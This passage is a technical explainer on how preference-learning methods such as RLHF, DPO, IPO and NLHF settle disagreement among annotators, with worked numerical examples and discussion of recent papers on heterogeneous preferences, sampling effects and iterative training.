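If every group labels every comparison, we can recover differences in average reward exactly by using only the comparisons on which all the groups agree. In the summary example, three people, one from each group, would all choose the medium summary over the short one 2.5% of the time (0.731 × 0.047 × 0.731) and the short one over the medium one 6.9% of the time. The ratio is 0.368, whose logarithm is −1. Dividing by three, the number of groups, gives −0.33, the difference in average reward. This works because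 the probability that all the groups choose a given summary is the product of their Bradley–Terry probabilities, so their log-odds add.

The method discards the other 91% of the comparisons, and the discarded share generally grows with the number of groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three groups of Bradley–Terry users, any loss for a direct method such as DPO must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree if it is to reliably find the best policy for average reward. The proof covers losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference. A team that trains directly therefore has to give up either the guarantee of reaching the right policy or most of its data. It could instead fit a separate reward model for each group, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons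 for DPO. That uses all the data, but the team needs to know which group each annotator belongs to.

The paper also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. The researchers kept sampling labels for each pair until the three groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels they discarded.

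### Choosing among three responses

Another option is to ask each person a more informative question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one binary comparison per person isn't enough to identify the types of user in a population. In their counterexample, half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so every comparison splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

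Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose half the people gain 2 units of reward for each step from short to medium to long, and the other half lose 2 units for each step. Each pairwise comparison then splits evenly. But if each person picks a favourite from all three, 44% pick short, 12% pick medium and 44% pick long. In an indifferent population, each length would get a third.

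Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that the whole distribution of tastes can be identified if enough people each pick one of three or more responses, without ranking them all. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough across the data, that which responses people see is unrelated to their tastes, and that extreme tastes are not too common.

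Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that binary comparisons are insufficient is too broad. Their proof covers one comparison per person, and their counterexample fails if the same people each make a second comparison. They themselves show that many varied comparisons from one person reveal that person's tastes, though the number required grows with the number of features. Ge and colleagues need only two comparisons per person because they pool answers across the population, which recovers the distribution of tastes but not any particular person's.

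Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, in which each user answered one question. They used a clustering version of DPO that trains one model per type. Giving users three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposed types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, and lowered it for the third type from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types reached 71–77%. The third option therefore helped the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but left most of the gap between them and the models trained with the true types.

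In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rewards depend on known features. In their model, rewards are normally distributed across people, and a person's rewards for different responses can be correlated, so someone who likes one formal answer may tend to like another. They prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise win rates, but that people's choices of the best of three responses identify the right one.

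This result casts doubt on attempts to measure disagreement from ordinary preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models on anonymous binary comparisons to estimate a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. To do this, they treat the rewards of the two responses in a pair as independent draws. That assumption fails if the people who love long summaries also dislike short ones, and pairwise data can't confirm that it holds.

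The estimates can still help detect when labels reflect conflicting preferences. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the better-fitting version attributed 89% of the variation in reward to the responses when trained on only helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The researchers also tried scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution, which penalises responses that do badly under either instruction. For one version of the method, this cut the rate of preferring harmful responses to jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing its accuracy on helpfulness.

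## Training directly on comparisons with DPO and IPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits a policy to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory it usually has the same optimum as RLHF, so the odds formula applies to both. The main exception is when one response wins every comparison in the data. This is common because most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the preference look unanimous even when people disagree.

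### Deriving the DPO loss

The formula for the optimal policy turns rewards into probabilities, and DPO uses it in reverse. Taking the logarithm of π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β ln Z cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ( β ln(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) )

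The expression in brackets is β times the margin Δ, the amount by which training has raised A's log-probability relative to B's. DPO puts this probability into the usual loss for a reward model, with Δ measured in the winner's favour:

L = −E[ ln σ(βΔ) ]

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β = 0.1. The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.8, so Δ = ln 4 / 0.1, or about 13.9. That makes A about a million times as likely as B, which matches the odds formula.

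In the gradient, each label pushes the margin towards its winner, with a weight equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At the optimum, the 80% of labels that favour A have a weight of 0.2 and the 20% that favour B have a weight of 0.8, so the two sides balance. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate. In this example, unweighted labels would always push 80 to 20 in A's favour, so the margin would never settle.

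Writing the reward in terms of the policy doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that subtracting β ln Z from any reward puts it in the required form, without changing the preferences it predicts or its optimal policy. In the example, rewards of 1.39 and 0 become 0.07 and −1.32.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived the equivalence for preferences that follow a Bradley–Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that it also holds for other preferences, as long as both methods fit the same comparisons and the best-fitting rewards are finite. The policy must also be able to represent any distribution, and the comparisons must cover every response that the reference can produce. Under these conditions, any mismatch between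 the Bradley–Terry model and the preferences affects both methods equally, so DPO also ranks responses by Borda count when people's tastes differ.

Without that coverage, DPO has many optima. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C a third each, but annotators compare only A with B, and 80% prefer A. At β = 1, policies of 80/20/0 and 40/10/50 have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the odds between A and B. In RLHF, the reward model's estimate for C would determine C's share. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that RLHF also samples and scores new responses during training, whereas direct methods use only the responses in the dataset.

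RLHF and DPO can also produce different policies if the responses being compared are sampled differently. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the earlier population, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 74.4%. If the reference model gives each response equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal odds of A over B are about 680 to 1 when annotators see all three responses equally often, and about 4,800 to 1 when they almost never see C. RLHF with a reward model trained on one of these datasets would therefore produce different odds from DPO trained on the other, even with unlimited labels.

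With limited data, RLHF and DPO make different errors. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares them in a simplified setting where everyone shares one reward, and rewards and policies depend on known lists of features. Leaving aside a term that both methods share, RLHF's shortfall in average reward shrinks like √(d_R/n) and DPO's like d_P/(βn), where n is the number of comparisons, d_R the number of reward features and d_P the number of policy features. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons with 100 reward features and 100 policy features give both methods a shortfall of 0.1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO's rises to 1. RLHF therefore does better when β is small or when the reward has fewer features than the policy. But if no reward of the assumed form fits people's preferences, both methods have an extra error. More data can't remove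 RLHF's, but a team can shrink DPO's by adjusting β.

Trained models can differ even where theory gives a single optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and compared several methods over 22 runs. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO was given the true reward. Since both methods have the same objective, PPO must not have reached the optimum.

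A common way of choosing DPO's reference model can also count preferences twice. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the responses when it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune another model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference. If people split 80/20 between two responses, this new reference also leans 80/20, so DPO exaggerates the majority's lead, just as it does when the reference and the annotators share a bias.

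### Pairs that look unanimous

The equivalence excludes data in which some response always wins, and Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO concerns this case. If A wins every comparison with B, the loss on the pair is ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)). This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so it is lowest when B's probability goes to zero. This is true at both β = 0.01 and β = 100, so a larger β no longer keeps the optimum near the reference.

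Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and one person labels the pair. DPO's optimum never produces the response that the labeller rejects, so one time in five it never produces A, which most people prefer. With ten labels split 8 to 2, the loss reaches its minimum at a policy that produces both responses. If β = 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, that policy produces A 80% of the time. Ten labels are still a small sample, since all ten would favour A about 11% of the time.

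With more responses, DPO has a finite optimum only if no group of responses wins all its comparisons with the rest. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, the optimum is the reference policy. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, there is no finite optimum. Azar and colleagues trained small three-response policies on this second dataset for 18,000 steps, and DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried. In a language-model dataset, most responses appear in only one comparison, so they either always win or always lose.

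RLHF has the same problem in principle, because only an infinite reward gap perfectly fits a pair where every label favours the same response. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because reward models underfit such pairs, partly because teams regularise the models. The finite reward gap then keeps the policy closer to the reference. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

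The objection matters most at large values of β. At β = 0.1, a model at the correct optimum for an 80/20 split already produces the minority's response only once in a million outputs, so reducing that to zero changes little. But if a team chooses β = 1 to preserve the 80/20 split, unanimous labels prevent it from doing so.

### How IPO limits the margin

Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces log-odds with win rates. It maximises

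E[ P(y beats z) ] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where y comes from the policy and z from the distribution that supplied the comparison data. Averaging over z turns the first term into the Borda count of y, written b(y). The objective then has the same form as the one for RLHF, with b(y) as the reward, so its optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(b(y)/β) / Z

With two responses, b(A) − b(B) equals p − ½ however often each appears in the data, so

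output odds = reference odds × e^((p − ½)/β)

A win rate can't exceed 1, so this factor can't exceed e^(1/(2β)). At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, an 80/20 split in favour of A gives odds of e³, so A gets 95.3% of the outputs. A unanimous preference for A gives odds of e⁵, so A gets 99.3%.

IPO doesn't need a reward model either. Its loss on each comparison is

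(Δ − 1/(2β))²

so every label sets a target for the margin in its winner's favour. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If all the labels favour A, the margin stops at 5. If 80% do, the targets average 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, which is the exponent in the formula.

Comparing IPO with DPO at the same β exaggerates the difference between them, because β is relative to win rates in IPO and to log-odds in DPO. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as win rates, so the last column of the table uses a β four times as large for DPO. All figures are A's share of the outputs when the reference model is evenly split.

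| People who prefer A | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 98.3% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 99.9999% | 97.0% |
| 95% | 98.9% | Over 99.9999% | 99.94% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

On this fairer comparison, the methods nearly agree on close splits and differ only when the labels are lopsided. At a small β, IPO does not protect minority preferences. With β = 0.01, an 80/20 split gives odds of e³⁰, or about ten trillion to one, in favour of the majority's response. At a large β, IPO keeps producing responses that everyone rejects, and with β = 0.25 such a response gets 11.9% of the outputs.

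In the three-response test where DPO always converged to A, IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. The policy that minimises the IPO loss on those three comparisons gives A a probability of 45%, B 32% and C 23% when β = 1, and 96%, 3.4% and 0.1% when β = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues also report a test with four responses in which DPO and IPO chose different winners at β = 0.1. IPO chose a response that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose one that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But that choice can't be DPO's optimum if annotators compare every pair equally often, because IPO's choice has a higher Borda count (0.69 against 0.50) and a fitted Bradley–Terry reward about 0.85 higher. DPO's choice must have come from uneven sampling or incomplete training.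 Azar and colleagues ran all these tests on tiny tables of probabilities and left experiments on language models to future work.

### Early stopping, label smoothing and shared weights

A DPO run never reaches an infinite margin, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits the overfitting. The gradient from a unanimous pair also shrinks as the model becomes confident. If the margin grows at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, reaching a predicted win rate of 99% takes about 23 times as long as reaching 80%. The drawback is that the length of training then determines how much probability the losing response keeps. A pair with only one label, considered apart from other pairs, stops at the same margin whether people split 55/45 or 99/1 on it.

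Label smoothing treats every label as having a small chance, ε, of being wrong. The loss on a unanimous pair is then lowest when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, which keeps the margin finite. With ε = 0.1 and an even reference, the winner gets 90% of the outputs at β = 1. At β = 0.1, its odds are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the policy still almost never produces the loser. Smoothing also distorts correctly measured splits, turning 80/20 into 74/26.

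Probably the most important protection is that a network uses the same weights for every pair, whereas the objection treats each pair separately. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand similar requests for a drink, each with one label, and 80% of the labels are for coffee. A network that can't tell the requests apart does best by predicting an 80% chance of coffee for each one, as if it had a thousand labels on one pair. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, which suggests that this averaging does happen.

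It stops working once the network can memorise individual labels, which becomes easier with more parameters and more passes through the data. Azar and colleagues are therefore right about the loss, but its optimum is a poor guide to what a model learns from a large, varied dataset that it sees once or twice. The optimum is a better guide when the model makes many passes through a small dataset, or when an unusual prompt has no close neighbours in the data.

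### How sampling changes the ranking

With three or more responses, IPO's optimum depends on the alternatives that annotators see, just as fitted rewards do. Chen and colleagues analyse this dependence for a single round of training and then for repeated rounds. (Their β is 1/β here.)

Bad alternatives make IPO's policy more moderate. Suppose people split 80/20 between A and B, and both always beat a third, nonsensical response. Comparisons with the nonsense add equally to A's and B's win rates. If nonsense makes up half of the sampled responses, the gap between those rates falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and at β = 0.1 A's share of their combined probability falls from 95.3% to 81.8%. DPO's odds between A and B don't change. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for populations with a few serious responses and a long tail of bad ones. As sampling shifts towards the better responses,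 IPO's gaps between the serious ones widen, so a team that improves the model that generates the responses it compares will get a more one-sided policy at the same β.

Sampling can also change which response comes first. Suppose narrow majorities prefer A to B (51%) and A to C (55%), while 95% prefer B to C. If annotators see all three equally often, B's Borda count is 0.65 and A's is 0.52. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three equal probability, IPO makes B about 3.5 times as likely as A. A comes out ahead only if C makes up less than about 2.4% of the sampled responses.

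Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such failures for every set of preferences. Whatever the distribution, IPO breaks three rules in some cases:

- If one response beats every other by majority, it should be the most likely.
- If every member of a group beats every response outside the group, the members of the smallest such group should be more likely than the rest.
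- If the majorities form a consistent order, the probabilities should follow it.

A sampling distribution chosen to suit the preferences can satisfy the first two rules. If nearly all the sampled responses are the majority winner itself, the winner's Borda count is close to one half, because it ties with itself, and every other response scores below that. The third rule is harder to satisfy. Take four responses with these results:

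| Response | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| B | – | 90% | 80% |
| C | – | – | 60% |

The majorities rank A first, then B, C and D. IPO ranks A above B only if A and B together make up more than two thirds of the sampled responses, and it ranks C above D only if C and D together make up more than half. These shares would add up to more than the whole, so no sampling distribution can make IPO reproduce the majority ranking.

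DPO has the same ranking failures because it ranks responses by the same Borda count. The failures disappear when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. Every Bradley–Terry model has this property, as do some mixed populations, including the one with win rates of 70%, 70% and 74.4%. When preferences are strongly transitive, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling, although the sizes of the gaps still vary with the sampling.

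### Replacing the reference after each round

Many teams train in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's responses, and some also replace the reference with the latest model. With fixed rewards, as noted earlier, k rounds that each use the previous round's model as the reference have the same effect as one round at β/k. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the first reference gives them equal probability, and β = 1. Each round multiplies A's odds by only 1.5, so no single round looks extreme, but A's share rises from 60% after one round to 69% after two, 88% after five and 98.3% after ten. If every round kept the original reference, A's share would stay at 60%.

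Some teams replace the reference only partly. Chen and colleagues model this with a geometric mean that weights the current policy by α and the original reference by 1 − α. With fixed rewards, the policy eventually converges to the one a single round at β(1 − α) would produce. At α = 0.9 and β = 1, a 60/40 split therefore also ends at 98.3%.

IPO slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Each round multiplies the model's odds of giving the preferred answer by e^((p − ½)/β). At β = 1, if preferences split 60/40, a model that starts at 50% reaches 73.1% after ten full replacements and 99.3% after fifty.

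Drawing the comparisons from the current policy has a different effect from replacing the reference. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) study an online version of IPO that samples both responses from the current policy and keeps the reference fixed. The opponents in the Borda count now change with the policy, so training can settle only where

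π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/β)

Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each of two players earns its win rate minus its KL penalty, so neither player could do better by switching to another policy. Online DPO generally converges to a different policy. When there are only two possible responses, the two methods reach the same policy only if people are evenly split between the responses.

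### When repeated rounds oscillate

The online equilibrium exists even when majorities form a cycle, but repeated training may not reach it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. The table shows repeated rounds of IPO at β = 0.05 with a fixed, uniform reference policy. Each round trains the policy to the optimum on comparisons between responses sampled from the previous round's policy.

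| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 18.6% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 45.3% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 21.0% | 23.0% |

At the start A is the most common opponent, so training favours C, which beats A. The policy then moves to B, which beats C. After four rounds it is back at A with a larger lead than before, even though people's opinions haven't changed.

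For a symmetric three-way cycle, Chen and colleagues prove that IPO oscillates around the even policy when

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

Here a is the majority's lead over 50% (0.1 in the example) and λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy. For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large. With 60/40 majorities, a fixed reference and λ = 1, IPO is unstable when β is below 0.058 and DPO is unstable when β is below 0.23, so the values of 0.01 to 0.1 that teams commonly use for DPO are all unstable. At β = 0.1, mixing in responses from a fixed source makes DPO's even policy stable once less than about 43% of the sampled responses come from the current policy. If the reference is replaced completely after each round, any sampling from the current policy causes oscillation at any β.

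Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, which for IPO in this example is a β above about 0.087. These thresholds all assume that every round reaches its optimum before anyone collects new comparisons. A round that stops earlier moves the policy less, so real training should be more stable than the thresholds imply.

### Collapse and the simulations

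When preferences are strongly transitive and some gaps are strict, the policy can collapse onto one response. Chen and colleagues prove that if each round's policy becomes the next reference, the top response eventually gets all the probability at any β. Replacing the reference only partially avoids full collapse, but the final policy becomes more extreme as β(1 − α) shrinks. They say that a more diverse original reference can't fundamentally prevent this. The original reference's odds keep their full weight when α is below 1, but they are easily outweighed when β(1 − α) is small.

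They tested the theory on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. Of the resulting sets of preferences, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained cycles. They then applied the IPO and DPO formulas for up to 3,000 rounds, without training any language model.

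The strongly transitive sets behaved largely as predicted. Raising α or lowering β concentrated the final policy, in many cases almost entirely on one response. Chen and colleagues also used the theory to attribute collapse to sampling from the current policy, but in their simulations, more of this sampling left the final policy slightly less concentrated. With only two responses, the amount of this sampling makes no difference, because the Borda gap is p − ½ whatever annotators see.

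Across the cyclic sets, oscillations grew as β fell or λ rose. Raising α also strengthened them for IPO but had little effect for DPO. In one IPO example, the policy settled when α was 0.45 and λ/β was 0.4, but oscillated when λ/β rose to 8. Chen and colleagues report that raising α to 0.9 instead also caused lasting oscillation. This is surprising because a stability calculation like theirs implies that the swings should shrink by about a tenth each round in that case.

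The 118 cyclic sets are 1.6% of the prompts, but this figure doesn't estimate how often real majorities form cycles, because judging each pair on a different quality can create a cycle that no annotator's scores contain. In a real population, people who care about different qualities would all judge the same pair, and averaging their choices would give different win rates.

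## Deciding how disagreement should be settled, and what each method delivers

Every training method applies some rule for settling disagreement, and a team usually adopts that rule without meaning to when it picks a loss function. It could instead decide first what the model should do when people disagree. Five aims have serious advocates: producing responses in proportion to their support, maximising average reward, following the majority, doing the best for the worst-off group, and using a maximal lottery, which is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons.

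Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer B to A by a gap of 4. The first group picks A in 88.1% of comparisons and the second in 1.8%, so A wins 53.6% overall. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, and β = 0.1 wherever a method has a KL penalty. In the table, each group's less preferred response has a reward of zero.

| Aim or method | Probability of A | Reward of the 60% | Reward of the 40% | Average reward |
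|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice, no penalty | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Standard RLHF | 81% | 1.61 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group, no penalty | 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Mixture of the groups' own policies | 60% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Regularised NLHF | 59% | 1.18 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| Proportional output | 53.6% | 1.07 | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| Highest average reward | 1.8% | 0.04 | 3.93 | 1.59 |

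The RLHF figure comes from the odds formula. A's preference odds are 1.154, and the tenth power of that is 4.18.

This figure depends on how sharply people choose as well as on what they prefer. If everyone's choices were half as sharp, A would win only 48.6% of comparisons and RLHF would give it 37% of the outputs. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, A would win 60% of comparisons and get 98.3% of the outputs. As in the earlier summary example, sharper choices reduce the influence of the stronger preference.

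### Proportional output

The case for proportional output is clearest when a model answers the same question for millions of people. If 40% of them prefer an answer other than A, a model that always gives A never gives them what they prefer. Always giving the majority's answer also makes the output unstable. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a penalty, when support for a response rises from just under half of the population to just over half, its share of the outputs jumps from 0% to 100%.

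They propose two requirements. A response's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first, and no group smaller than the whole population should be able to push its favourite to 100% by misreporting its preferences. They prove that RLHF and NLHF without a penalty violate both. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response, satisfies both most fully. It produces A 60% of the time, like the mixture in the table. Nobody gains by misreporting a favourite under this rule, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of such a rule.

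Proportional output is usually defined by pairwise wins, which gives A 53.6%. It isn't obvious that A's share of wins should be its share of outputs. The gap between 53.6% and 60% exists only because the first group's choices are less consistent, and more careful answers would close it without anyone changing their mind.

With more than two responses, win rates don't sum to 1. Suppose everyone ranks ten responses in the same order. Win rates against the other nine then range from 100% for the best response to 0% for the worst, and they add up to 5. A model that produced responses in proportion to their win rates would therefore produce everyone's favourite only 20% of the time, while random dictatorship would produce it 100% of the time.

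First-choice shares avoid this problem, but Kim and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can't reveal them. Suppose half a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and nobody puts B first. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair again splits 50/50, but now half the people put B first. Win rates do set an upper limit. A response's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate, because people who consistently rank it first never pick a rival over it. A team that wants exact proportions has to ask people for their favourites.

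As the earlier 80/20 example showed, proportional output also gives people the response they prefer less often than always following the majority would.

### The majority's choice

Following the majority gives the largest number of people the response they prefer, and it requires no assumption about how much anyone cares. The objection is that it ignores how much people care. In the 60/40 case, always giving A denies the minority a gain of 4 to give the majority a gain of 2.

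The response most people prefer can still lose most comparisons. If the 60% preferred A by only 0.5, they would often pick B, and A would win just 38% of comparisons. A team that replaces each pair's labels with the most common label would then train the model towards B.

Fitting a reward also doesn't guarantee that the majority's preferred response comes first, because the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison, but with one label per pair, the "majority" is just that person's choice.

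Majorities can also form a cycle, which leaves no winner. If there are three responses and every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the number of annotators grows. It approaches 100% only as the number of responses grows. The same paper cites a theorem that a cycle becomes almost certain with more annotators, but that can't be true for a few responses. Real rankings also have more in common than random ones, which should make cycles less likely.

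### Average reward and the geometric mean

The invariance argument described earlier, that adding a constant to one person's rewards shouldn't change the outcome, supports average reward. A simpler argument is that someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would expect a reward of 1.59 from the policy in the last row of the table, and at most 1.39 from any other row.

Maximising average reward under a KL penalty has a neat interpretation. Let w_g be group g's share of the population, r_g its reward, and π_g the policy that would be optimal for that group alone. Then

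π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(Σ w_g r_g(y)/β) = Π [ π_ref(y) × e^(r_g(y)/β) ]^(w_g) ∝ Π π_g(y)^(w_g)

The middle step works because the shares sum to 1. The best policy for average reward is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the groups' own policies, rescaled to sum to 1. Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling, and the usual KL penalty combines several reference models in the same way.

As before, the combined log-odds are a weighted average of the two groups' log-odds. The first group's policy has log-odds of +20 for A and the second group's has −40, so the average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4, which gives A a probability of 1.8%. A mixture of the two policies averages the probabilities instead and gives A 60%.

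The geometric mean is much better at producing compromises. Suppose we add a response C that gives the first group a reward of 1.8 and the second 3.6, which is 90% of what each gets from its favourite. The geometric mean produces C 99.99% of the time. The mixture produces it only 7.9% of the time, because each group's own policy mostly chooses that group's favourite. Under the mixture, the first group gets an average reward of 1.20 and the second 1.85, so both would be better off if the model always gave C. Anyone who favours proportional output for fairness has to accept such losses or define proportionality to account for second choices.

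The main objection, explained earlier, is that ordinary comparisons can't reveal average reward. If the second group's gap of 4 were instead a gap of 2 that its members judge twice as carefully, A would get 98.2% of the outputs instead of 1.8%. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. But even with perfect measurement, some people would object to a model that gives 60% of its users what they prefer only 1.8% of the time.

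### The worst-off group

An egalitarian aim is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. If A has probability q, the first group gets 2q and the second gets 4(1 − q). The lower of these is highest at q = 2/3, where both groups get 1.33. A KL penalty at β = 0.1 doesn't change this result, because each unit of probability moved towards the even reference would lower the first group's reward by 2 and the penalty by only 0.07.

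But the answer depends on where each group's zero is set. If zero is each group's favourite response, so that the aim is to minimise the largest loss, q falls to 1/3. If both groups' rewards run from 0 to 1, q is 1/2. A team could therefore defend any q from 33% to 67% as best for the worst-off group.

Halpern and colleagues discuss a less extreme option, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. A response that gives everyone a utility of 2 scores higher than one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. In the 60/40 case, with each group's worse response at zero, Nash welfare is maximised when (2q)^0.6 × (4(1 − q))^0.4 is largest, which is at q = 0.6 whatever the sizes of the two utility gaps. This gives some support to sharing outputs in proportion to group size, at least when there are only two responses.

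Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put the egalitarian aim into practice. They first prove what they call an impossibility result for training with one reward. They measure the loss to a group as the difference between the best score it could get from a policy of its own and the score it gets from the shared policy, both under the group's own reward and including the KL penalty. Their lower bound on this loss is proportional to

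ε × (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much further its preferences are from some other group's than anyone else's are. Small groups with unusual tastes therefore lose most. (Their proof outline squares a term that appears unsquared in the final formula, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact size.)

In the 60/40 case, RLHF gives the second group a loss of 3.18 and the first a loss of 0.34. Most of this loss comes from making both groups share one policy. The max-min policy is also shared, and it lowers the second group's loss only to 2.60 while raising the first group's to 0.60.

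The training method has two stages. The first stage starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second trains the policy, at each step raising the reward of the group that is currently worst off. Because the first stage groups people by their choices, it needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made each comparison.

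Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 users in two groups with different tastes. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, policies trained on such unbalanced data beat the original model 54–56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45–46% by the minority's. The max-min policies beat it 55–58% of the time by the majority's standards and 56–60% by the minority's.

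Each of these win rates comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points, but the minority gained in all three pairs. A single reward trained on equal numbers from both groups came close, at 54–56% and 52–54%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weighting the groups equally, which is far simpler than max-min training if a team knows who belongs to which group.

### Maximal lotteries and NLHF

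A maximal lottery is the solution to a two-player game. Each player chooses a distribution over responses, a random person compares one response drawn from each, and the player whose response that person prefers wins. A distribution is a maximal lottery if it wins at least half the time against any distribution the opponent might choose. One always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, so in the 60/40 case the output is always A.

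Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards such a policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The policy's reward is its predicted win rate against a geometric mixture of itself and the starting model. With a KL penalty, NLHF has the same equilibrium as the online version of IPO described earlier.

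For two responses, NLHF's equilibrium is also the same as ordinary IPO's solution. A's odds are e^((0.536 − 0.5)/0.1), or 1.43, which gives the table's 59%. As with IPO and DPO, the difference from RLHF's 81% comes from the units of β, and at β = 0.025 NLHF would also give A 81%. Some versions define the payoff as the share of wins minus the share of losses, which doubles the payoff gap between the two responses and gives A 67% at β = 0.1.

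NLHF differs more from RLHF when there are three or more responses. Because its preference model estimates the preference for each pair directly, NLHF's solution doesn't depend on which responses annotators saw most often, provided the model has enough data on every pair.

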